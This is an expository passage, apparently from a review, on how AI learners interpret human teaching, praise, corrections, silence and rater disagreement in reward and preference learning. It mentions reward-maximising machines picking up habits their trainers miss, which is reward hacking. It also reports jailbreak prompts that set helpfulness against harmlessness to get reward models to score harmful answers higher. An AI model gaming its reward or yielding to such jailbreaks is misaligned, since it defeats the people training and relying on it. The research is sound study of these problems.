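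People also adjusted their routes when they hardly needed to. In another experiment, with usable data from 59 participants, the task was to reach one of three goals, so arriving was enough to show which goal it was. For the two goals where the route could help, the Show group still took the more revealing approach in 1.8 of every 3 trials, compared with about 1 of every 3 for the Do group. The Show group also swerved more often than the Do group on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

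Ho and colleagues then fed the coloured-tile routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. It recovered the tile values more accurately from the Show routes, so even a literal learner benefited from a person's effort to teach. (Researchers later used these routes to test robots.)

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the 464 recorded routes to human observers, who judged which colours were safe. Watching a Show route instead of a Do route multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied them by 1.14. The second figure may be too low, because observers who weren't told could have guessed the intention from the looping. Still, the difference between the two effects agrees with the mathematics of the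 rectangle game, where a helpful teacher reduced the number of examples needed far more than the learner's awareness of being taught did.

The Do and Show groups knew the rules equally well, and a few sentences of instruction caused the difference between their routes. A robot watching people who don't know that it is learning from them should therefore expect routes like the Do group's, and it would be wrong to treat a colour they happened to avoid as a warning.

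### A toy with four functions

A learner who expects a complete lesson can also learn too little. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. They built a toy out of coloured pipes that squeaked when a child pulled out a yellow tube. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror that reversed the viewer's face.

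In the taught condition, an adult said she would show the child how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice. In the interrupted condition, she did the same, then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the naive condition, she claimed to have just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and then repeated the action. In the baseline condition, she demonstrated nothing. In every condition, she then invited the child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

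| Condition | Play time (seconds) | Different kinds of action | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Naive adult | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The taught children tried fewer things and found fewer of the toy's other functions. They also spent 68% of their playtime on the squeaker, compared with 53% after an interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. They had good reason to conclude that there was nothing else to find, because a helpful adult who knew of a light would have shown it to them. An interrupted lesson doesn't support that conclusion, even though the adult used the same friendly words and made the toy squeak in the same way.

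A second experiment, with 64 children, repeated the finding and added overheard lessons. Children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, compared with 0.75 for those who overheard a lesson to another child, 1.00 for those who saw the adult squeak the toy for her own pleasure, and 1.31 for those who overheard the same lesson given to a parent. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that a lesson for another child is meant for someone who knows about as much as the listener, while a lesson for a parent might leave out things that would be new to a child. They concede that children may have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although those children learned the squeak equally well.

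Whether this is a good way to learn depends on the teacher. If the adult had shown all four functions, the children would have learned everything and had no reason to search for more. But she deliberately left out three, so by trusting her the children missed functions they could have found. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that even an honest expert can't demonstrate what nobody has discovered yet. They suggest letting learners explore before the lesson.

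Shafto and colleagues cite a similar drawback in ten-month-old babies. In an experiment by Topál and co-authors, an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container, then hid it under another in full view. Babies often kept searching under the first container, and did so more often when the adult had made eye contact and called their names. One explanation is that they took the hiding game as a lesson about where toys belong. A learner that expects teaching may therefore read a general rule into an event that concerned only one toy at one time.

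### Praise as a comment on an action

A person who teaches with rewards might intend them as something for the learner to earn as often as possible, or as comments on what the learner just did. These two uses often look the same. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues designed a task that distinguishes them.

Online participants had to train cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without walking on the flowerbeds. The garden was a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each participant saw 24 different dogs take one step each, and reacted to each step using a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to treats (+1).

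If the treats are rewards for the dog to collect, the trainer has to avoid accidentally rewarding it for going round in circles. A dog could walk three correct steps up the path, cut down through the flowerbeds and return to where it started. It would earn praise for the correct steps, a scolding for entering the flowerbeds, and perhaps praise again for leaving them. If the praise outweighs the scolding, a dog that wants rewards should repeat the loop forever and never enter the house.

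Participants' feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, a little more than one serving of treats. The researchers also asked which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would like. By those answers, 36 of the 39 participants with usable data had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. Such loops were about as common among another 80 participants, appearing for 36 of the 40 who gave only physical feedback, such as a tap or a rub, and 35 of the 40 who gave only verbal feedback.

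This is strong evidence that people don't design their rewards for a learner that maximises them, but weaker evidence for any particular interpretation. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which neither account had predicted. Most of these sixteen had said beforehand that the dog should reach the house, so they had probably understood the task. A robot that interpreted their praise as "that was the right next step" would learn to move back and forth along the path.

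People also adjust their feedback over time. When 37 participants trained a single dog that improved day by day, the big loop still earned +0.67 at the end. In a longer version, after the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days, the loop's average value was no longer clearly different from zero, though each correct step still earned some praise. People could have started to manage the dog's incentives, or they could equally have seen less need to comment on something the dog already knew. In further experiments, people trained live learning programs, including some that exploited rewards, and the bias towards communication remained.

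*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) explains why people might also prefer to learn this way. For example, a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences might not care for them at first, but still be writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading the work. A student who wanted only praise should have stopped when the praise did. If the student instead learned something about good writing from the praise, that knowledge remains useful. The paper also notes that machines built to maximise human praise often unlearn their early training or pick up habits their trainers don't notice.

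Mott and Solomon (2025) asked people about punishments aimed at a person and punishments aimed at an action. Participants thought the two kinds send different messages. When a character in a story mistook one kind for the other, participants based their predictions of the character's later behaviour on that mistaken belief. Real offenders might behave differently from these predictions. But if people expect a punishment's effect to depend on how its recipient interprets it, they have reason to choose a punishment for the message it sends.

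### Judging the teacher

A learner that relies on teachers needs a way to notice the bad ones. In experiments described by Gweon and colleagues, a teacher demonstrated one function of a toy, and children rated the teacher as less helpful when the toy had other functions than when it had only that one. Everything the teacher showed them was true, so the children were judging what the teacher had left out. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, report that six- and seven-year-olds rate teachers this way, and that even four-year-olds prefer the teacher who shows more when they have to choose between two.

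Bass and colleagues then tested whether people excuse a teacher who left something out through ignorance. They showed 1,024 adults a cartoon in which a man discovers some or all of a gadget's four functions and teaches some or all of what he found. Two functions were useful (the time and the weather) and two were not (a beep and a "hello"). People rated teachers higher when they taught more functions and more useful ones. For the same lesson, they rated a teacher lower if he knew more, because he had knowingly held something back.

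Their model of these judgements reverses the usual problem. It takes the teacher's knowledge as given and works out how good a teacher he is:

P(lesson | what he knows, α) ∝ exp(α × value to the learner − cost of the lesson)

Here α measures how much the teacher cares about the learner's benefit. At α = 0, he tends only to choose lessons that take little effort, and as α grows, he teaches more of what is useful. Applying Bayes' rule to an observed lesson gives an estimate of α. With two adjustable parameters, the model explained 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 versions of the story. This α plays much the same role as the α in the recursive equations, and a learner that knows what the teacher left out can estimate it.

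These results call for some caution. The participants had already seen all four functions, which a real learner wouldn't have. They also didn't fully allow for the teacher's ignorance until they had thought about it. After answering questions about what the teacher knew and intended, they raised their rating of a teacher who had known and taught only one function by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also excluded 462 people, about three in ten, mostly or entirely for failing simple questions about what the teacher had found and taught. A company that collects training data from online workers may get similar inattention without such easy questions to detect it.

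Gweon and colleagues group these findings under the name inferential social learning. In their account, people learn from others by using everyday psychology, a rough model of how people's actions follow from their beliefs, their goals and the effort involved. Learners use this model to work out why a teacher chose an example, and teachers use it to predict what a learner will conclude. When a lesson conflicts with what learners already know, they can revise their opinion of the teacher, give the teacher's examples less weight or look elsewhere. Children are therefore more selective than the common picture of them as sponges or copycats suggests.

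Children use the same psychology when they teach. In one experiment, only three of a toy's twenty buttons played music. Children who were teaching someone new to the toy pressed all twenty, because pressing only the working buttons might suggest that they all worked. If the learner already knew that only a few worked, the children pressed just those three. Shafto and colleagues describe a related study by Rhodes and co-authors, in which six-year-olds taught a fact about dogs. The children tended to use three different breeds as examples instead of three dalmatians. Three dalmatians would leave a learner unsure whether the fact was only about dalmatians.

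Gweon and colleagues warn against applying this account directly to machines, because two people share many concepts that a machine may lack. The experiments largely avoid this difficulty. In the rectangle game, for example, everybody knew that the answer was a rectangle, and in the coloured grid there were only eight possible sets of rules. The participants had also agreed to help, and some earned more if their partner did well. Such studies can show that people can choose examples for a learner's benefit and often do so when asked, but not how often they do it while rating a language model's answers for hours, with no clear idea of what the model has already learned.

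### Learning from an expert without inference

People may also be doing less reasoning than these models suggest. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searching a grid for rewards while an expert searched nearby. The learners did not try to work out what the expert wanted or believed. One kind gave a bonus to any action it had seen the expert take from a given spot. It soon performed as well as the expert, and still did after the expert left. Most of the learners that watched the expert came to value actions more as the expert did, and those that built an internal map of the grid ended up with a map closer to the expert's.

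A person who learns quickly from an expert, and comes to share the expert's view of the world, may not have inferred anything about the expert's mind. But the simple methods had limits. Once the expert had gone, one learner that had followed the expert without building a map did worse than a similar learner that had been alone from the start. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the bonuses from watching the expert could mislead learners, and only those with a map fully recovered.

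The better evidence for inference comes from experiments that keep the example the same and change only the reason for it. Children responded differently to the interrupted demonstration and the completed lesson, although the adult pulled the same squeaking tube twice in both. A rule that gives a bonus to observed actions would have produced the same behavior in both cases. The children might have been following a slightly richer rule, such as exploring more after an adult breaks off, but that rule would already depend on why the demonstration stopped.

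## Models that interpret rewards, labels, corrections and silence

Besides giving demonstrations, people give evidence of what they want when they rank answers, write down goals, push a robot's arm aside, switch the machine off, or watch it work and do nothing. A machine needs a teacher model for each of these kinds of evidence.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a recipe that covers most of them. The modeller first lists the options the person was choosing from, including any they passed over without much thought. Then the modeller maps each option to something the robot could do, because a reward function can score a route across a room but not a shove or a sentence. The Boltzmann choice rule supplies the likelihood:

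P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here C is the set of options, c is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the robot behaviour it stands for, and r is a candidate reward function. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief about r.

### A rug, a push and an off switch

Suppose a robot is bringing its owner coffee, which is worth 3 points to her. The direct route crosses a rug, and the detour around it takes longer, which subtracts 1 point. If she minds wheels on the rug, crossing it subtracts 5 points, and otherwise it subtracts nothing. The robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that she minds, and β is 1.

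Say the robot shows her both routes and she picks the detour. If she minds, the direct route is worth −2 and the detour 2, so she picks the detour with probability e²/(e² + e⁻²), or 0.98. If she doesn't mind, the direct route is worth 3 and the detour is still worth 2, so the probability falls to 0.27. Her choice raises the robot's belief that she minds to nearly 79%.

She might instead switch the robot off, unasked, just as it reaches the rug. The robot treats pressing the switch as choosing the route so far followed by standing still, which is worth 0, and doing nothing as choosing to finish the direct route. She presses with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.05 if she doesn't, so the robot's belief that she minds rises to 95%. The press is stronger evidence than the comparison because someone who didn't mind would be giving up her coffee for no reason.

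This inference depends on the robot correctly identifying the owner's options. If she could also have nudged the robot onto the detour, the same press supports a belief of only 77%, since even an owner who minded would probably have nudged it instead. The robot knows the options in a comparison because it offered them, but it has to guess them for most other behaviour.

| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the robot takes it to stand for |
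|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Any other route | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot | Any other push | The planned route, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Gives an instruction | Any other instruction | Every route that complies, all equally likely |
| Praises or punishes | The opposite | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person expected instead |
| Leaves a room in some state | Any other state | The past actions that would have led to that state |

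Some of these readings recover information that a literal one would miss. If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, the robot could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. An unworn carpet next to a worn path suggests that people have avoided the carpet, even though the robot never saw them do it.

When a person gives several kinds of feedback, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, provided the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In simulations on small grids, demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

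But when people can give several kinds of feedback, which kind they choose is also evidence. In one simulation, a robot was heading for lava and every available correction would still have taken it through the lava, so the simulated person switched the robot off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the shutdown. This works only if people weigh the alternatives. When the simulated person picked a kind of feedback at random, the same reasoning gave the robot badly wrong beliefs, and the paper recommends not using it for such people.

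### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot still has to infer what its designer intends even when the designer has written down a reward function. In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

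Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to behaviour she truly likes in the situations she had in mind. This doesn't require her to be able to state her true reward, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as knowing it only implicitly. In symbols,

P(true | written) ∝ P(true) × exp(β × V(written, true)) / Z(true)

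V(written, true) is how well the robot does in training, judged by the true reward, when it follows the written one. Z(true) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward that Alice could have written instead.

A small example shows why Z matters. The training map has a short route over grass and a dirt path that takes 1 more point off the robot's score. Alice can penalise grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or ignore it, which sends the robot over the grass. She penalises it. Let β be 3, and suppose grass actually takes either 2 points or none off the score, with equal probability.

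The robot took the dirt path, so V is −1 and exp(3 × −1) is about 0.05 whether or not Alice minds grass. Only Z differs. If the penalty for grass is 2 points, Z is 0.05 + 0.002, because ignoring grass would have led to worse behaviour. If grass is harmless, Z is 0.05 + 1, because ignoring grass would have worked much better. Dividing by Z makes "Alice minds grass" twenty times as likely as the alternative, or about 95% probable.

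The same calculation leaves the robot's belief about lava at its prior, because the training map has no lava. Each reward Alice could have written would produce equally good behaviour on that map whether lava is harmless or deadly, so V and Z are the same in both cases. The robot learns that it can rely on what Alice wrote about grass but not on what her reward happens to imply about lava. To work this out, it needs to know where she tested the reward.

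Z is hard to compute in realistic cases because Alice could have written any of infinitely many rewards, and evaluating each one means planning the robot's behaviour under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z in two ways. The first sums over a limited sample of possible rewards. In the second, the robot works out its training route under Alice's reward, treats it as a route she demonstrated β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

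The robot still has to choose a plan while uncertain about the true reward. Suppose a shortcut over lava saves 4 points, and crossing lava is equally likely to lose 6 points or none. The shortcut gains 1 point on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of candidate true rewards from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In the worst case the shortcut loses 2 points, so the robot goes around the lava.

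They tested this on simulated maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava added in the test maps. When the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain, including lava, inverse reward design reliably kept it off the lava, while a robot that literally followed the written reward often drove in. The method also helped when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. Alice's reward had relied on sensors that always agreed in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

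A harder version had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot still did better than the literal one. All the methods performed poorly when the robot first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since it could then mistake lava for the target.

These results show that the method can work, but the tests involved no human designers. The program drew the written reward at random in the simpler tests and always used the same values in the harder ones. The method also assumes that a designer's errors are independent, but a real designer might repeat the same kind of mistake. A robot that avoids everything new will also avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

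### Learning from silence

Alice wrote her reward before the robot started work, but a trainer who watches the robot can respond to each action or stay silent. Many learning programs ignore an action that gets no response, or count it as a reward of zero. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues show in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that this can waste a lot of information. Silence means "wrong" when the trainer rewards successes and ignores errors, and "right" when the trainer only punishes errors.

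Their model treats feedback as a comment on an action, much as people in the dog-training experiments seemed to use praise. The trainer misjudges whether an action was correct with probability ε. She then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks it was correct and μ⁻ if she thinks it was wrong. This gives

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer who mostly gives rewards, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner starts with four actions that it considers equally likely to be correct, one silence lowers the probability that the action it tried is correct from 25% to about 5%. With a trainer who mostly punishes, so that the two μ values swap, the same silence raises that probability to 67%. If the two values are equal, silence carries no information. Praise is 19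 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one for either trainer, because the μ values cancel out of the ratio.

After every response, the learner uses these likelihoods in Bayes' rule to update the probability that each action is right in that situation. This version needs to know the trainer's habit in advance. A second version infers the habit as it goes, using situations where open praise and punishment have already shown which action is right. For each situation it picks the action with the highest score:

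score = u × (praises − punishments) + v × silences

The weights u and v are averages over all possible habits, in which habits that better explain the training so far count for more. The weight v is positive if silence seems to follow correct actions and negative if it seems to follow errors. The learner alternates between recalculating the weights and choosing actions until its choice stops changing.

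Loftin and colleagues tested both versions online. Volunteers trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The rats came from twelve directions, and the dog could run up, down, left or right. In one study, 71 people trained at least one dog to the end. The learner with a fixed habit reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numbers to add up.

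That result doesn't show that silence helped, because the fixed-habit learner assumed that the trainer was equally likely to stay silent after correct and wrong actions, and so ignored silences. Its advantage must have come from treating feedback as a comment, or from counting only the last response to each action while the other two learners added up repeated presses.

A second study, which 26 people completed, was a better test of silence. The learner that inferred the trainer's habit reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the fixed-habit learner. The two were about equally fast at getting three quarters of the dog's responses right. This makes sense, because the learner has to know some right answers before it can tell what the trainer's silence means.

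How much a model can gain from interpreting silence depends on who the trainers are. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) found that trainers mostly rewarded successes and ignored errors in 125 of 227 sessions from the two volunteer studies. However, the researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, where that method is common. When paid online workers did the same task, they gave explicit feedback for both successes and errors in about 86% of sessions, which leaves few silences to interpret.

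Tests with simulated trainers, on a larger grid with 192 possible tasks, measured how well the learner does when it assumes the wrong habit for its trainer. The table gives the average number of steps the learner took to identify the task.

| Trainer's real habit | Learner infers the habit | Learner assumes both | Learner assumes mostly rewards | Learner assumes mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
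| Rewards and punishes | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

A learner that infers the trainer's habit does almost as well as one that knows it from the start. A learner that assumes the opposite habit does worse than one that ignores silence, because it takes each silence after an error as approval. So a designer who isn't sure of the trainer's habit should let the learner infer it, at least when the trainer has one of these habits and sticks to it.

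*Learning Something from Nothing* makes consistency a condition for learning from missing feedback, but trainers aren't always consistent. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one habit in about 85% of sessions. In 7%, they mostly gave rewards at first and later punished errors as well. One volunteer explained that mistakes were forgivable while the dog was new to the task, so silence early in that session meant something different from silence near the end. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, question the related assumption that a trainer's feedback doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves. If people praise a robot for doing better than they expected, they will stop praising it as it improves, even though its actions are still right.

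### Raters of uneven quality

Unlike feedback from a single dog trainer with one habit, the labels used to train large models come from many people, some more careful than others. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) traces the standard way of handling these differences to Dawid and Skene. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when each label is the right one. It can therefore represent a rater who often says "tie" to avoid committing, as well as one who is careless.

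Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance. The procedure starts with a guess, calculates the probability of each answer given everyone's labels, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the raters' tables, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

It may seem odd that a program can grade people without an answer key. The simplest case, which *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses, gives each rater a single probability p of being right. For yes-or-no questions, if two raters make mistakes independently, then

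(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1) = 2 × (how often they agree) − 1

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two values that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.64. This equals (2p − 1)², where p is Ann's accuracy, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the modeller also has to assume that raters do better than chance.

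Weighting answers by each teacher's accuracy can overturn a majority vote. If Ben and Cal say yes and Ann says no, the evidence for yes is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, while the evidence for no is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The probability of "no" is therefore 9/(9 + 6) = 60%.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model assumes each rater behaves the same way throughout and raters' errors are independent given the true label. Agreement between raters is evidence of accuracy because of the independence assumption, which is the more likely of the two to fail. In the Linda problem, for example, most people give the same wrong answer, so a program that graded raters by agreement would mark down the few who got it right.

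Huang, Zong and colleagues apply the Dawid and Skene model to language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). Raters compare two answers and choose one or call a tie, and the procedure estimates each rater's table of error rates along with the preference it treats as true. They weight each comparison by how strongly the reliable raters agree, whereas ordinary training on the majority choice would treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. With equally reliable raters and the scaling parameter set to 1, their formula gives a 5–0 vote a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote a weight of 0.51. They report that the method improves on standard training methods.

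A simpler approach keeps the Boltzmann choice rule and gives each rater their own β, so that the reward model learns less from erratic raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this useful but points out that it describes each rater with one number that doesn't change with context. A doctor who is reliable on medicine but guesses about tax law would have the same β for both.

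### Raters who want different things

Grading raters makes sense if there is a right answer for them to miss. But some disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It can be who the rater is, what instructions they were following, or what mood they were in. (It can also be something the rater saw and the machine didn't.)

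One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 20 points. Showing it then gains 3.2 points per user on average. But users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons, so the standard reward model scores the answer that includes it about 1.4 lower, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

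Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. With enough data, an answer's rank depends on how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over everyone, and not on how much anyone cares. The ranking still matches average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, but the Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, since someone who badly wants one answer to win can vote against its strongest rival regardless of what they think of that rival.

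More data won't fix this. If the low-income students gained only 2 points each, showing the information would cause an average loss of 0.4 points, but everyone would still vote the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average-benefit ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons.

A learner can at least notice that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

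Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that people judge the answer very differently for reasons the model can't see.

They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without giving the model labels for which criterion each rater had used. The answers themselves explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on only one kind of comparison, but 53% when they mixed the two, so the model had detected the hidden difference.

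The spread is also useful for safety. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and some work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The standard reward model, trained on the mixed data, scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts. This fell to 13% with a model that learned spreads and then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without the pessimistic scoring, the same model did worse than the standard one, at 32%, so, as in the lava example, estimating the uncertainty helped only when the system acted cautiously on it.

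Those spreads are hard to estimate because comparisons alone can't determine them. A preference of 76% fits a gap of 1 point between answers whose standard deviations are both 1, but it also fits a gap of 2 points if both are 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the general form of this problem by collecting two extra yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether it is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. These labels supply information that comparisons can't, and the method beat the alternatives on four datasets where raters disagree.

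Other recent methods try to learn what each person wants. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of types of people, each with its own reward function, and studies whether a model can infer a newcomer's reward from a few of their choices. It supplements those choices by assuming that the newcomer resembles people the model has already learned about. Privacy can limit methods like this. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that an earlier method, variational preference learning, which fits a reward to each user, needs to know during training who gave which label. Distributional preference learning doesn't need identities, but it is mainly meant to detect hidden differences rather than to serve each new user.

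A system that knows people differ must still decide how to handle their differences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse raters can choose one target and discard other acceptable answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the more basic point that some raters have no stable preference between two answers and pick one because the form requires it. A model that assumes every click reflects a preference will infer preferences that these raters don't have.

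A 3–2 vote could come from two careless raters, two groups with different values, or five people who didn't much care. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that designers first have to decide what the raters are for. If raters stand in for the designers, disagreement is noise, and designers can overrule them. If they provide evidence about a fact, the majority may be a good guide to it. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the split is part of the answer, and averaging the votes discards it. Coyne also considers raters who, as a representative sample of the public, have some authority to decide how the system behaves. In that case, marking down dissenters as unreliable would be more like discarding their votes than correcting an error.

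## Learning algorithms tested on simulated and real teachers

When raters want different things, there may be no right answer to score a learner against. To measure how much a teacher model helps, researchers therefore usually start with one teacher and one known goal, and they often write a program to play the teacher. Programs cost less than human participants, who can also get bored. But if the program picks examples using the same equations that the learner uses to interpret them, it is about the most favourable teacher that learner could have, so success with it is weak evidence that the learner would succeed with people.

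### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watched people drink coffee in the morning and adopted their reward function would want coffee for itself. An easy fix is to make the robot's goal to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the ordinary method assumes that the demonstrator does the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot that has sat too long on the hotplate.

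The formal definition of their two-player game lists the possible states of the world, each player's possible actions, and the probability that a pair of actions leads from one state to another. A reward function scores each step using a parameter θ. The human sees θ at the start and the robot doesn't, though both know how likely each value was beforehand. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action, and both get the same score. Nobody has to add a bonus for teaching or learning, because a robot that knows more earns more for both players.

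Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which makes it much easier to find than in cooperative games generally. But this pair is the best the players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ, and real users and robots can rarely do that.

They also prove that acting optimally in isolation isn't always the best way to teach. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

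An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this behavior will therefore make 90 staples if she makes two staples, 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot's hundred items are worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 points on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, specialising earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, while mixing earns 51. She should therefore mix, even though the robot expects her to act as an expert and specialise, whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

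The theorem proves only that such games exist, and the gain in this one is tiny, averaging about 0.27 points on a total of 69 over all values of θ. The robot responds exactly as before, so the whole gain comes from the human's change of strategy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in simulations. A programmed human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself. In the paper's example, the expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, whether the reward depended on 3 features of the map or on 10. Robots received the same amount of demonstration in both cases, so the comparison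 shows that they learned better but doesn't measure whether they could learn from fewer examples.

In these simulations, the robot wrongly assumed that its teacher was an expert who wasn't trying to teach. It still learned more, because the teaching program knew which learning algorithm the robot used and chose a route to suit it. Similarly, in the coloured-tile experiment, an ordinary algorithm learned more from people who were trying to show it something.

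### Four recipes in a simulated kitchen

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let the robot adapt to the teaching as well. Their human follows the Boltzmann choice rule, and the robot uses the same rule as the likelihood in its update:

P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, b; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | θ, b) × b(θ)

Here, a is the human's action, b is the robot's belief before the action and b′ is its belief after it. Q is how well the pair can expect to do from now on if the true goal is θ. An action is worth more if it leaves the robot with a more useful belief, so Q depends on b′. But b′ depends on how likely the human was to choose each action, which depends on Q. The solution is a fixed point, a set of action probabilities and beliefs that are consistent with each other. A program can find one by starting from the last turn and working backwards.

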